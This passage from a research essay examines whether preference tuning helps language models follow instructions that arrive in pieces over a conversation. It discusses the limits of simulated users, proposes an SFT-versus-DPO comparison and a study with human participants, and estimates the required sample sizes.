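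A measure can also fail to detect the benefit. Yoon and colleagues found that DPO barely changed TACT's task scores but sharply raised its win rate. Other gains depend on the situation. Moshi's engagement rose, for example, but with trade-offs in coherence and relevance in longer conversations.

The sharding experiments are also limited by their simulated users, who eventually reveal everything the model needs. Laban and Hayashi cite a study in which people given complete instructions passed on every detail only 34% of the time. Real users also misunderstand questions, change their minds and give up. Laban and Hayashi therefore expect larger losses with real users, though people who correct mistakes quickly could make them smaller.

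A simulator's quirks matter more when researchers use it for both training and testing, as Wang and colleagues did. They asked three annotators to tell real users from simulated ones in 50 pairs of conversations. The annotators answered "human" 48% of the time, "simulator" 32% and "can't identify" 20%. But the paper doesn't separate these answers by whether the user was real or simulated, so we can't tell how often annotators mistook the simulator for a human.

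### A test of transfer

A cheap first step would be to run the sharding test on the SFT and DPO versions of one open model, such as Olmo 3. If preference tuning makes models worse at handling instructions that arrive in pieces, the DPO version's score should drop more than the SFT version's when the instruction is split up. Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* provides the code, and the original experiment cost about $5,000 for 15 models.

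A fuller test would need human participants. Researchers could train three versions from one base model: an SFT version, a preference-tuned version, and a version with further SFT on the preferred replies. The third would help separate the effect of comparing replies from the effect of seeing more good ones. To keep the models' reply lengths similar, they could choose training pairs of similar length, check the trained models' replies in a pilot, and retrain if the lengths still differed. All versions should respond at the same speed.

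Participants would use the versions without knowing which was which, on several tasks that the preference data didn't cover:

- planning a trip that has to satisfy a list of constraints
- repairing a program that has hidden tests
- writing a letter that outside readers will judge
- asking clear factual questions, where a request for clarification only wastes time

Each participant would receive the goal as pictures and rough notes, so they couldn't paste in a complete instruction. The researchers would record the task result, the time taken and the participant's rating. They would report these separately for each task, because an average across tasks could hide that a version writes better letters but annoys people who ask simple questions.

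This would take many conversations. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, each version needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

conversations per task. A rise from 60% to 70% requires about 350, so three versions and four tasks would need some 4,200 conversations. Detecting a gain as small as CollabLLM's on maths, from 12.5% to 16.5%, would take about 1,200 for each version on that task alone.
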